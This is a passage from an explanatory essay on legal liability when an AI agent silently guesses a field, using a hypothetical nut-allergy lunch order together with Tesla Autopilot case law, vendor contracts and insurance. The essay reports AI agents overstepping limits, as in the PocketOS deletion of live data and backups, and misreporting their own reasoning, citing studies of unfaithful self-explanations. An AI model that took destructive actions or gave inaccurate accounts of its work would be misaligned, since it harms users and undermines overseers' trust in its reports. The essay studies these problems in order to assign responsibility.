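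In September the Regional Court of Aachen followed the Munich court. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes how Google's AI Mode attributed another professor's criminal conviction to a doctor. He complained twice, and Google declined to act. The judges thought Google would have found the error if it had put his objections to its own AI. They gave more weight to a specific complaint to the company than to users' general awareness that AI can be wrong. A vendor that answers a report of an invented allergy entry by pointing to its standard disclaimer would take a similar risk.

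### Presenting AI output as your own

English judges have not yet decided whether an AI system can make a statement on somebody's behalf. Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce acknowledges this gap in its legal statement. The Taskforce expects judges to look at how a business presents the output. According to Slaughter and May's summary, the Taskforce thinks a court would probably treat a chatbot on a company's website as speaking for the company, as the Canadian tribunal did with Air Canada's chatbot in *Moffatt*. A person who merely passes on information as AI-generated, and has no knowledge or belief about it, is probably not responsible for its accuracy.

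The lunch order falls into the first category because it went out in the event company's name and the caterer had no sign that software had chosen the word "none". Freshfields report that the Taskforce also considers liability more likely if a business publishes AI output without oversight, and no one at the event company was reviewing its orders.

Adding "generated by AI" to every order seems unlikely to protect the company from liability. A friend who is forwarded a chatbot's answer with that label is free to ignore it, but a company that submits an order expects the kitchen to cook from it. The company also chose the AI agent and gave it permission to order, so it is doing more than passing on someone else's words.

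In any event, the guest's claim is for negligence, not misrepresentation. The Taskforce would focus there on careless decisions in design, testing and deployment that allowed the false output. An "AI-generated" label would not change whether those decisions were careless.

### When nobody reads the output first

OpenAI's warnings worked because the accusation could harm Walters's reputation only if somebody believed it. CMS's *UKJT consultation* draws a similar point from the Taskforce's draft: if people know that a tool makes things up, its false statements may do less harm to a reputation, which would limit damages. But an allergic reaction doesn't depend on what the office manager believes, and the AI agent had already sent the order by the time she could have doubted it.

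A notice on her screen that "AI can make mistakes" might prompt her to check the date and the price, but she can't check an allergy entry that the screen doesn't show.

The same notice could hurt the event company more than it helps, because it helps prove that the company knew its AI agent could be wrong and still let orders go out unreviewed. The vendor would use it to argue that the event company should bear more of the blame, and the guest could also use it against the company. The vendor could still be liable to the guest, particularly if a safer design was available.

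Suppose instead that every order includes a line warning the caterer that an AI agent placed it and that it may contain errors. If one such order in 20 contains a guessed allergy entry, a kitchen that heeds the warning must phone 20 clients to catch one guess, which takes 100 minutes at five minutes a call. A warning only on the order with the guess would be a flag, and the kitchen would need to make only one call. With the warning on every order, most kitchens would soon stop calling, and a court would have to decide whether ignoring it was careless.

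A notice to the guests is no more promising. The organizers might put a card on the buffet stating that AI ordered the food and that they accept no responsibility for mistakes. In England, section 2 of the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 stops a business from using a notice to exclude liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence. Under the same section, knowing about such a notice does not by itself mean that a person has accepted the risk. A card warning that a dish may contain nuts is different, because a guest who reads it can eat something else.

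A&O Shearman still list disclaimers among the safeguards for businesses that use AI, alongside record-keeping and human oversight. That seems sensible for a chatbot whose answers people read before acting. But when an AI agent acts alone, a disclaimer without human oversight does not help anyone discover the guess.

### What the vendors' contracts provide

Large AI companies' contract terms for business customers resemble ordinary software terms. In the versions in force in 2025, both OpenAI's Services Agreement and Anthropic's Commercial Terms of Service made the customer responsible for judging whether output was accurate and suitable for its purpose, with human review where appropriate. Anthropic's terms also required customers to give their own users a general notice not to rely on factual claims in the output without checking them.

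These clauses depend on a person checking the output before it is used. The older OpenAI terms in the Walters filing described ChatGPT as a tool for producing "draft language", which users had to verify and revise before publishing. A user has no time to do that when an agent deletes data in nine seconds. Anthropic's 2025 consumer terms extended the warning to actions, advising users not to rely on outputs or actions without confirming that they were accurate, but if an action can't be reversed, confirmation afterward may only reveal the loss.

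The two companies' business terms set financial limits similar to each other's and to Google Cloud's. Each generally limited its liability to the fees the customer had paid over the previous 12 months and excluded many indirect losses. The companies also promised indemnities, meaning that they would cover certain claims by outsiders against the customer, but these were mainly for intellectual property claims. An indemnity might help if an AI agent copied a copyrighted photograph into a menu, but it would not normally cover a claim by a guest made ill by the menu's contents.

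A contract can also require the customer to indemnify the developer. OpenAI's terms required business customers to cover claims arising from applications they had built on its services. If the lunch vendor had built its ordering agent this way, it might have to pay for a lawsuit against the model developer, while its own claim against the developer would be limited. The event company has a separate contract with the vendor, probably on similar terms, and the prices in that contract would set the cap on its claim.

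Vendors that use such terms may lose customers. Visa is working with OpenAI on AI agents that shop for people. In *AI and Liability*, Bruce Schneier (2026) asks whether Visa will take responsibility for a purchase the customer didn't want, and why anyone would trust the system if it won't. A large customer can negotiate a higher liability cap or a special indemnity for mistaken actions, but a small event company that clicks "accept" usually can't.

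### A $60,000 injury and a $12,000 cap

Suppose the event company pays the vendor $1,000 a month, and the contract caps each side's liability to the other at the last 12 months' fees, or $12,000. The guest sues the event company alone and recovers $60,000. Even if the vendor was mostly to blame, the event company can get back no more than $12,000 from it and must bear the other $48,000.

The cap's effect depends on what the parties would owe each other without it. Suppose a court would put 70% of the blame on the vendor and 30% on the event company, and the guest can recover the full amount from either. If the contract's terms also apply to claims between the two companies to share the loss, the final split depends heavily on which one the guest sues.

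| Contract between the vendor and the event company | Guest sues the event company | Guest sues the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| No limits | Event company bears $18,000, vendor $42,000 | Event company bears $18,000, vendor $42,000 |
| Each side's liability capped at $12,000 | Event company bears $48,000, vendor $12,000 | Event company bears $12,000, vendor $48,000 |
| The same cap, but the event company gives the vendor an unlimited indemnity for outside claims | Event company bears at least $48,000 | Event company bears $60,000, vendor nothing |

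With a mutual cap, most of the loss stays with the company that pays the guest first. The indemnity runs only one way and shifts nearly all of the loss to the event company, even though that company is less to blame. But if the event company becomes insolvent, the vendor still owes the guest $60,000 and can't collect on the indemnity.

None of these terms reduces the guest's claim, because a contract between two companies can't take away the rights of someone who never agreed to it. The terms do matter when a deployer, such as a hospital, has paid its patient and wants a contribution from the developer. *New tech old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) explains that the limits in the contract between the deployer and the developer apply to that contribution.

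If the contract also excludes "indirect or consequential" loss, that clause may hurt the event company more than the cap. The vendor could argue that the guest's compensation falls into that category and that it owes nothing. The event company would reply that the guest's claim is the direct result of a false allergy entry. Courts read those words differently, so a deployer would do better to have the contract expressly name third-party injury claims as recoverable.

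### Terms that courts may refuse to enforce

English law's ban on excluding liability for negligent injury protects the injured person, but it gives less help to a business that wants its supplier to share the cost. In *Thompson v T Lohan (Plant Hire) Ltd* (1987), a company hired out an excavator with a driver, whose negligence killed a man. His widow recovered damages from the hire company, which then relied on its contract to pass the cost to the customer. The Court of Appeal allowed this because the widow's rights were unaffected. An AI agent is also hired equipment whose operation the supplier largely determines, so a vendor could cite the case to support an indemnity from the event company.

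If the vendor's cap appears in its standard terms or limits liability for negligence, the 1977 Act generally lets an English court enforce it only if it was reasonable when the parties made the contract. If the cap is a fixed sum, the court must consider what resources the vendor could expect to have and how far it could have insured itself. A wealthy vendor that could insure itself cheaply would find a $12,000 cap harder to justify than a start-up that no insurer would cover. But judges are reluctant to rewrite bargains between experienced businesses. The Act's test also usually doesn't apply to international supply contracts, or to contracts governed by English law only because the parties chose it.

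American courts mostly enforce caps on damages between businesses for ordinary carelessness and breach of contract. But Section 1668 of California's Civil Code voids contracts that exempt people from responsibility for their own fraud or willful injury, and in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025) the state's Supreme Court held that this also rules out a cap on damages for willful injury. An unflagged guess alone would rarely count as willful injury, since nobody at the vendor meant to hurt the guest. A vendor that knew its agent invented medical entries, and hid the reports, would be at greater risk of losing the cap.

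German courts are stricter about standard terms, even between businesses, and often refuse to enforce clauses that limit liability for gross negligence. The EU's new Product Liability Directive bars manufacturers from contractually limiting or excluding their liability to the injured person. The directive leaves businesses more freedom to divide the cost among themselves, subject to national law.

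Consumers get more protection than companies. If an individual had bought the AI agent to organize a family party, courts in England and the EU could disregard an unfair limit on liability even if the buyer had clicked to accept it. The event company bought the agent for its business, so it can't rely on that protection.

### Who insures a guess?

If the vendor's cap leaves the event company to pay $48,000, the event company's insurer may cover it. A general liability policy normally covers claims for injury to outsiders, and one that doesn't mention AI may cover the guest's claim just as it would if a clerk had typed "none". Errors and omissions insurance, which covers mistakes in professional or technical services, is more relevant to financial loss. Many such policies exclude bodily injury, so a software vendor with only this cover could be uninsured for the guest's claim.

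In *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, James Li, an actuary at the insurer Amerisure, matches some hypothetical mistakes by AI agents to existing types of insurance. He treats leaked login credentials as a cyber insurance claim, and a settlement offer sent to the wrong claimant after an agent misreads an inbox as an errors and omissions claim. Li thinks it is clearer who is legally responsible than how to price the risk. AI agents leave thin records of what they did and why, and the same agent may behave differently the next time, so insurers have trouble telling whether a loss was a one-off and predicting future losses.

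Some insurers have responded by excluding AI altogether. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and harms such as defamation. Its definition of generative AI includes systems that produce text, so an insurer could argue that the exclusion applies to an AI agent that wrote "none" on a form. The insurer W. R. Berkley had already drafted a wider exclusion for some professional and management policies, which applies to almost any use of AI.

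An exclusion applies only if the insurer adds it to the policy, so two event companies with the same AI agent could have very different cover. The one that renewed with the broad exclusion might have to pay the $48,000 itself. A deployer should therefore read its renewal documents together with the vendor's cap, because the exclusion and the cap can leave the same loss uncovered.

Specialist insurance is also available. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering policies, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, that can cover damages and legal costs when an AI tool performs worse than expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched the same year and combines insurance for AI agents with audits against its own safety standard. An auditor who tests how an agent handles blank required fields could find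 the lunch problem before a guest encounters it.

If such a policy pays only when the AI agent's performance falls below an agreed level, one wrong guess is not enough to trigger a payment. Suppose the insurer and the event company agree that the agent should complete 95% of its orders correctly. If it completes 96% correctly and one of the failures puts a guest in hospital, it has met the target, and the policy may pay nothing toward the $60,000.

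## What changes when the agent flags the particular guess?

Flagging the particular guess gives the office manager one specific thing to check, which a general notice does not. If she ignores the flag, the vendor and the event company can blame her. How much of the blame they can pass to her depends largely on when she gets the flag and what she can still do about the guess at that point.

### Four versions of the lunch order

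In each version a guest with a nut allergy suffers $60,000 of harm, and only the AI agent's message to the office manager changes.

If the agent doesn't flag the guess, she knows only that lunch is booked. The event company may know that its AI agent sometimes fills in fields by guessing, and the vendor knows what its tests and customer complaints have revealed. Only these two companies could have easily prevented the injury, with a built-in question or a review. Nobody makes a decision after their omissions and before the kitchen prepares the food, so the guest has a fairly simple argument on causation.

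Suppose instead that the agent writes to her before it submits the form. It explains that the caterer asks about allergies and nobody has mentioned any, so it plans to enter "none", and it asks whether that is right. The agent waits for her reply, and she approves the entry without first asking anyone about allergies. She now knows that the entry is a guess, and she could have corrected it with one email to the guests.

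The claims against the two companies become much weaker. Under the look-or-ask standard, the agent may rely on an assumption that the user lets stand after the agent has raised it, and the guest can hardly call the product defective for not asking when it did ask. The guest could still criticize the default, because an agent with no information should offer to enter "not known". If a court found the default neither careless nor defective, the guest would have a claim only against the office manager and her employer. If the companies were partly at fault, her approval probably wouldn't break the chain of causation, since she knew only that nobody had checked, not that a guest was allergic.

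The agent could also place the order at 9:00, then tell her at 9:01 that "none" was an assumption and that the caterer accepts changes until 11:00. That can be better than waiting for her answer, because a late order may mean no lunch. In the earlier invented figures, one question in ten went unanswered and a missed lunch cost $200, so waiting cost an average of $20 an order. Ordering first and flagging the guess at once would reduce the expected harm to about $3 an order, from the one flag in ten that nobody answers in time.

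In this version, what she knew depends on when she read the message. If she read it at 9:05 and did nothing, she is almost as much to blame as if she had approved "none" in advance. If she was in a meeting until noon, she learned of the guess too late, and the companies had relied on a safeguard that worked only while she was at her desk. The guest would have good grounds for calling a single message inadequate, because a reminder at 10:30 or a copy to the event company's staff would have taken almost no effort.

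In the last version, the agent reports that lunch is booked and saves a 300-line log, in which one line reads "allergies: none (no source)". The office manager can open the log but has no reason to, so she knows no more than if the agent had recorded nothing. The same is true of the event company unless its staff review logs. The vendor, however, is worse off than in the silent version. It can no longer argue that its software couldn't distinguish a guess from an answer, because the software had marked the guess and only needed to show her that line. The vendor would argue that it had disclosed the entry, but Cerner made a similar argument about the screen where the surgeon could have seen the real start time, and the majority in that case still thought a jury could find the design defective.

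### Dividing the $60,000

Most American states divide a loss by comparative fault, in which the jury assigns each party a percentage of the blame, so the effect of an ignored flag depends on who was injured.

Suppose the plaintiff is the guest, and the jury puts 60% of the blame on the office manager for approving "none", 25% on the vendor and 15% on the event company. The guest did nothing wrong, so the total award is still $60,000. Because the agent flagged its guess, the office manager is now a defendant too, and her share is $36,000. The vendor's share is $15,000 and the event company's is $9,000. The office manager's employer would normally have to pay her share, because ordering the lunch was part of her job.

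The division matters to the guest if one of the defendants can't pay. In England the guest can claim the whole sum from any of them, and whoever pays can seek a contribution from the others. Some American states have a similar rule, but others make each defendant liable only for its own share. In those states, if the user was a volunteer at a club with no money or insurance, the guest might collect $24,000 from the two companies and not recover the other $36,000. The vendor would then save money by proving that the user had ignored a flag, even though the guest never saw the flag.

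A guest who works with the office manager may also be unable to sue their employer or a colleague for negligence. If the lunch was part of their job, American workers' compensation law would usually bar such a suit and entitle them to set benefits without proof of fault. They could still sue the vendor and the event company.

Suppose the office manager is the one with the nut allergy. She skims the flag, approves "none" and eats the dish. Her own fault reduces what she can recover in a negligence claim, and in some states she can recover nothing.

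| State rule | She is 20% at fault | 50% at fault | 60% at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damages fall in proportion to her share (California, New York) | $48,000 | $30,000 | $24,000 |
| Nothing if her share is over 50% (Florida, Texas) | $48,000 | $30,000 | $0 |
| Nothing if her share is 50% or more (Colorado, Georgia) | $48,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Usually nothing if she is at fault at all (Maryland, Virginia) | $0 | $0 | $0 |

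In Texas, then, if the vendor persuades the jury to raise her share from 50% to 51%, the defendants save about $30,000. The vendor's best evidence would be a clear flag that she can be shown to have opened.

Under English law, by contrast, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce says contributory negligence "can reduce but not extinguish liability for harm". Mishcon de Reya note that the Taskforce added a discussion of this defence to the final version of its legal statement. Pinsent Masons quote its examples, which include a user who fails to follow "the instructions and warnings supplied by an AI system" or to intervene when errors first emerge. A court may then reduce the user's damages based on how serious the fault was and how far it contributed to the harm.

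In another of the Taskforce's examples, a driver follows an AI system's route despite knowing of serious hazards that a different route would have avoided. That driver knew about the danger, whereas a user who sees a flag may know only that nobody has checked for one. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026), in *What's new in the UKJT's final legal statement on civil liability*, identify two themes in the Taskforce's analysis: whether the user was acting commercially, and how far they verified the output. On that approach, a judge would probably expect more checking from an office manager feeding 40 people than from a parent ordering for a birthday party.

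The rule protects only a user who already has a claim. The office manager recovers nothing in England either if the flag was good enough to amount to reasonable care by the vendor, or if her decision to ignore it was the only legal cause of the injury. The EU's new Product Liability Directive is less favourable to the injured person than the English rule, because a court may reduce the manufacturer's liability or disallow it altogether when the injured person's own fault also caused the damage.

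### The driver who had been warned

In *Benavides v. Tesla* (2025), a Florida jury divided the blame for a death between the maker of an automated system and a driver the system had repeatedly warned. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S through Key Largo with Autopilot engaged. Autopilot could steer and control the car's speed, but it required an attentive driver. McGee dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and Dillon Angulo were standing beside the SUV, and the crash killed her and seriously injured him.

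According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), the car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the SUV, but sounded no alert about any of them. About 66 seconds before the crash, it had shown McGee a message that the cruise control would not brake, because he was overriding it with the accelerator. It showed another about 1.65 seconds before the crash, when Autopilot shut off. At 62 mph, a car travels about 150 feet in that time.

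Autopilot had also warned McGee many times about his inattention. It had locked him out 23 times in three months, and on the final trip it had already locked him out once and sounded five warnings. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* explains that a driver could clear a lockout by putting the car in park and then back into drive. Tesla recorded the pattern but did not significantly restrict his use of Autopilot.

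Tesla argued before the trial that everybody knows it is dangerous not to watch the road. Judge Beth Bloom asked instead whether it was obviously dangerous to rely on Autopilot to avoid a collision, and held that reasonable people could disagree, given how Tesla had promoted Autopilot.

She also considered the owner's manual, which drivers had to read on the car's touchscreen. Florida's rule against claimants who never read a warning doesn't apply if the warning's inadequacy kept them from reading it. *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* (Stempel, 2025) reported that the failure-to-warn claim survived partly because Autopilot's risks might be hard to extract from that manual. The guest's lawyer could make the same argument about one line in a 300-line log.

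The jury put 67% of the blame on McGee and 33% on Tesla. Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* (2025) gives the compensatory damages as $129 million, with $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo. Tesla's share was about $42.6 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which required clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. Tesla's total came to about $243 million. Benavides Leon's family had settled separately with McGee.

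The verdict may still be overturned or the award reduced. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that Bloom refused to overturn it in February. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the case as pending there. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, has asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive award to three times the compensatory damages. Based on Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, the reduced punitive award would be about $128 million.

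Tesla had to pay even though McGee was clearly careless. The closest equivalent in the lunch example is the buried log entry, because in both cases the system had the crucial information and did not bring it to the user's attention in time. But the percentages are a poor guide. McGee was pressing the accelerator and had a legal duty to watch the road, which is much more responsibility than an office manager has for a form that software fills in. The claimants also alleged several defects, so nobody can tell how much of Tesla's 33% was for the missing alert.

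The claimants probably fared better because they weren't in the Tesla. Marquette University Law School notes that in the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, the driver had been drinking and the jury put no blame on the company. Florida now applies a stricter rule than it did when McGee crashed. A driver who was 67% to blame and sued there today over his own injuries would recover nothing.

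### How mock jurors treat an ignored flag

A real verdict doesn't reveal what the jury would have decided if the human had received no warning, or a better one. Researchers can test this by giving people different versions of the same case.

In a study published in NEJM AI in 2025, Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues asked members of the public to act as jurors in a claim against a radiologist who had missed an abnormality on a scan. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), 652 jurors read about a brain bleed and 682 about a cancer. The researchers randomly assigned each juror one of five versions of the case. Some jurors learned that an AI system had flagged the abnormality, others that it had missed it too, and some of each also learned the system's error rate. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that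 a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports the share who sided with the patient.

| What the jurors read | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist worked without AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI missed it too, and 1% of its all-clear results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI flagged it, and 50% of its flags are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

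Overriding a correct flag made the radiologist look worse to jurors than working without AI. Telling jurors that half of the flags were false alarms removed this effect in the brain-bleed case but made much less difference in the cancer case.

Bernstein thinks people tend to assume AI is perfect, and that learning its error rates corrects this. That explanation fits the false alarms better than the missed bleeds. An all-clear that is wrong only 1% of the time makes the AI look very reliable, so some jurors may have reasoned that a bleed it missed must have been hard to see. The jurors may also have been too forgiving about the false alarms. If half of the flags are right, each one means an even chance of a brain bleed, which is a strong reason to look again. An unchecked allergy entry is likewise worth asking about, even if most such entries turn out to be harmless.

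In a follow-up study published in Nature Health in March 2026, the researchers varied the radiologist's routine. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that 282 people read about a radiologist who overrode a correct AI flag. Nearly 75% found a breach of the duty of care when the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, after the AI flagged it. The figure was 53% when the radiologist had also read the scan before seeing the AI's result. The radiologist was equally wrong both times, so the jurors seem to have given credit for the extra check. An office manager who had asked the guests about allergies and received an incomplete answer would probably get similar credit.

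These studies are only a rough guide to AI agents. The radiologist was a specialist whose job was to read the scan, and the AI pointed out a danger rather than a guess of its own. The jurors decided only whether the radiologist had been careless, so we can't tell from the results how they would have divided the blame with the AI's maker. A closer test would vary the agent's message about the "none" entry and ask jurors to split the $60,000 among the vendor, the event company and the office manager.

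### Flags as a way to shift blame

A vendor could add flags mainly to have somebody to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the human closest to an automated system takes the blame when it fails, even if they had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, blaming the human protects the system and the reputation of its makers.

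Automation bias makes this more likely, because people tend to accept what a system proposes even when they have reason to doubt it. In Tang and colleagues' planning test, for example, volunteers often failed to supply the fact that would have corrected a wrong plan. A flag that presents "none" as the expected answer encourages the same reaction.

Too many flags, like too many questions, get ignored, a problem often called warning fatigue. An office manager who gets 30 trivial flags with every order will probably stop reading them, including the one about allergies. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla's appeal, argues that manufacturers shouldn't have to warn of obvious risks and cites a news article suggesting that warning labels may be pointless. If people ignore warnings, a vendor can't treat sending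 a flag as proof that the user understood it.

Courts can meet much of this objection by examining whether the flag gave the user a fair opportunity to prevent the harm. A message that arrives 1.65 seconds before a crash doesn't give the user that opportunity, and neither does a message that "some details were assumed", because it doesn't identify which ones. The alert McGee received a minute earlier is harder to classify, because it came in time and correctly stated that the cruise control would not brake, but didn't mention the stop sign or the SUV.

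The user must also be able to judge the flagged guess and act on it. If an AI agent flags that it assumed a particular setting for a scan, a radiologist can assess that assumption, but a receptionist using the same software probably can't. The office manager can find out about allergies, but if her screen offers only "confirm" and "cancel order", and cancelling would leave 40 people without lunch, she has no sensible way to respond that she doesn't know.

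Better design can reduce automation bias. One solution Bernstein suggested to AJMC (2026) was for radiologists to interpret each image first without the AI and then with it. The ordering agent could similarly ask the office manager whether any guest has an allergy before showing her a proposed entry, so that she has to think about the question instead of approving an answer.

A vendor may still be liable even if its flag was fair. Tesla had a record of McGee's 23 lockouts, and a vendor may have similar records of its users. If 98% of users dismiss the allergy flag within a second, the vendor has good reason to know that the flag isn't working. The office manager's lawyer could use those figures to reduce the manager's share of the blame, and the guest's lawyer could use them to argue that the vendor should have replaced the flag with a question that users can't skip.

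### Would vendors stop recording doubt?

Records of uncertainty can be used in court against the company that keeps them. In *Benavides*, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida allowed an expert to rely on the car's log data to show that the car had detected obstacles without sounding an alert. A vendor might conclude that it would face less legal risk if its software never identified its guesses.

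The U.S. Chamber of Commerce makes a broader version of this argument in its brief. It says the jury punished Tesla for leaving out further safety features simply because it had provided one, which "disincentivizes manufacturers from developing such technologies in the first place". The Chamber also points out that extra features have drawbacks. For example, a car that brakes for hazards outside its lane may brake for hazards that don't exist and cause a collision behind it. Needless flags also have drawbacks, though less dangerous ones.

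The lunch vendor does best with a clear flag. With no flag, the vendor and the event company together bear the whole $60,000. If the office manager ignores a clear flag and takes 60% of the blame, they bear $24,000, or nothing if the flag means they took reasonable care. A note buried in a log is the worst choice for them, because it shifts no blame to her and helps the guest prove that the software had identified the guess. A vendor thinking only of its legal costs would therefore flag its agent's guesses prominently or not record them at all. Negligence law discourages leaving them unrecorded, because it holds the vendor to what a reasonable developer would have built, but this deterrent is weak if the guest can't prove that the entry was a guess.

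Deployers and users may have reasons to avoid flags. The mock jurors were harsher on a radiologist who overrode a correct flag than on one who had no AI, so a hospital might prefer a tool that raises fewer flags. Baird told Penn State that the consequences of wrongly disagreeing with AI push radiologists to go along with it, and that patients then bear the burden of follow-up tests. An office manager who feared blame for ignoring a flag might email 40 guests about every blank field. If the event company turned the flags off to spare its clients this trouble, it would take back much of the blame, because the user would no longer have a way to learn of the guess.

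A more detailed record could protect users as well as expose them. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) proposes an open standard, still in draft, that would log an AI agent's refusal to decide, its request for human help and any human correction as separate events, so a deliberate refusal would no longer look like a timeout. For the lunch, such a log could show whether the office manager approved "none" or never replied. The standard would also turn a person's approval into a signed decision that others could replay years later. That would be strong evidence against an employee who clicked "approve" in one second, so in fairness the log should also preserve what was on her screen and how long she had to respond.

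## How can an injured person prove that the agent guessed?

The word "none" on the caterer's form looks the same whether or not anybody checked with the guests, so the form alone can't prove that the agent guessed. Most of the records that could prove it are held by the vendor and the event company, the two businesses the guest is most likely to sue. The guest normally has to show only that the agent more likely than not guessed, but even that can be hard without those records.

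### Five facts to establish

| Fact | Record that proves it | In the lunch example | Likely holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI agent was told | The user's message and the agent's standing instructions | "Order lunch for 40", with nothing about allergies | Vendor, event company |
| What its tools returned | The tool log, which lists each request and response | A form with a required allergy field, and no guest records | Vendor, event company |
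| What value it supplied | The submitted form | "None" | Caterer |
| What it disclosed, and when | Messages to the user, with times | "Lunch is booked" | Office manager, vendor |
| Whether a question would have changed the outcome | Testimony and old emails | How the office manager handled allergies at earlier events | Office manager, guests |

The first two rows prove the guess by elimination. If the records include everything the AI agent received, and none of it concerns allergies, the agent had no basis for entering "none." If even one tool response is missing, the vendor could argue that it contained the allergy information. Some agents also save notes from earlier tasks, so the guest's lawyer should ask for those too. If last month's order for the same office stated that nobody had allergies, the vendor could argue that the agent had some evidence, though perhaps not enough for a different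 group of guests.

The tool log might also show that the agent didn't guess. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), which tested agents in simple grid worlds, suggests that some failures come from how an agent acts on the information it has, rather than from missing information. The guest could still have a good claim over that kind of error, but not on the ground that the agent should have asked. Until the logs arrive, a careful lawyer would plead both that the agent guessed and, in the alternative, that it mishandled information it had.

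Logs can't settle the last row, because the agent never asked the question. The office manager has a reason to say she would have emailed the guests, and the vendor has a reason to argue that she would have typed "none" herself, so her past behaviour is better evidence than either side's account. If she emailed the guests every time an earlier caterer asked about allergies, a court would probably find that she would have done so again.

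Ordinary witnesses could prove most of this case. The guest can testify that nobody asked about allergies, the office manager can testify that she told the agent nothing about them, and the caterer can produce the form. Logs are more important when the agent relied on data that no witness saw, as happened at PocketOS.

### Is an AI agent's confession good evidence?

PocketOS seems to have better evidence than a log, because the agent said it had guessed. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Developer’s AI agent nukes live code and backups* quotes its reply when Crane asked why it had deleted the data: "I violated every principle I was given: I guessed instead of verifying." An American court could generally admit such a statement against the vendor if one of the vendor's employees had written it about their own work, but an AI agent is not an employee, and nobody can cross-examine it.

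The circumstances also make the reply less reliable. The model generated it after the deletion, in answer to a question that made clear something had gone badly wrong. One of its written rules was never to guess, so the word "guessed" may have come from that rule and not from any record of how the agent chose the command.

An agent's explanation of how it reached an answer may not be accurate. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Researchers who traced its internal computation found that it had partly used memorized patterns for numbers of about that size. When they asked how it had reached the answer, it described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one.

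The reasoning text that a model writes before it answers can be incomplete too. When researchers planted an answer in the prompt, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning text mentioned it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's about 39%. Both models are now old. Barez and colleagues cite a warning that such tests can overstate the problem, and they still recommend using reasoning text for monitoring. If the agent wrote "no allergy information, will enter none" before it submitted the form, that line would be much better evidence of a guess than an apology afterward.

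In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, the independent researcher Lee (2026) ran a test closer to Crane's question, because the models learned of their mistakes before explaining them. Six models matched three handwritten exam answers to writers aged 17, 28 and 45. Lee then revealed the ages and asked each model what had led to its choices. One model mentioned stereotyping in 68 of its 114 explanations. Given only the answers and the three age labels, the same model had the lowest accuracy of the six (23%) and the highest average confidence (88%). The study used only three texts, so it can't show how common this combination is, but it gives good reason not to treat fluent self-criticism as a sign of self-knowledge.

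Other results are more favourable. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes models trained to give random weights to different attributes when making choices. The weights the models reported correlated with the real ones at 0.54 and 0.50, where 1 would be a perfect match. But the models may have learned the weights as a fact about themselves during training, then recalled it without observing any decision. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence mixed and concludes that any ability to introspect is narrow and unreliable.

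The PocketOS statement is therefore more useful as a list of things to check than as proof. According to Crane, the agent also wrote that it hadn't read Railway's documentation or checked whether the volume was shared between environments. An injured person could check both claims against a complete tool log, which would contain any request for the documentation or for details of the volume.

Tool logs are stronger evidence because ordinary software writes them as each event happens, whether or not anything goes wrong. They can still be incomplete, and the company that holds them could alter them. An expert should compare the logs with outsiders' records, such as the caterer's copy of the order or Railway's record of the deletion command.

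### Running the order again

An expert can also test an explanation by changing one input and running the AI agent again. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this automatically. In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the output of a short piece of code in 26 of 30 responses because the names of two parameters, "max" and "min", had misled it. When the system renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30 responses.

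In another of their cases, which is close to an unflagged guess, a model invented a file name for a tool call because of a standing instruction to reply with "NO other text". Without that instruction, the model flagged the missing file. A similar finding about the lunch could change how the companies share the loss. Suppose the event company had told its agent to keep messages short, and an expert found that the agent asked about allergies once that instruction was removed. The vendor would then have a good argument that the event company had caused the agent's silence.

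The same method could test the vendor's claim that "none" came from last month's order. The expert would delete that order from the agent's input and run the task 30 times. If the agent still entered "none" about as often, the old order probably wasn't the reason.

Reruns show only how an agent tends to behave, so they can't establish what it did on the day. They also need the same model version, instructions and tool responses, so an expert may be unable to run them if the developer has retired the model. Cost is less of an obstacle. Each of Karvonen and colleagues' investigations cost about $1–2 in model fees, though an expert witness would charge far more. The researchers also found no sign that models have special knowledge of why they act. They trained two small models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behaviour, and neither predicted itself better than the other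 model did after the same training.

### Getting the records, or managing without them

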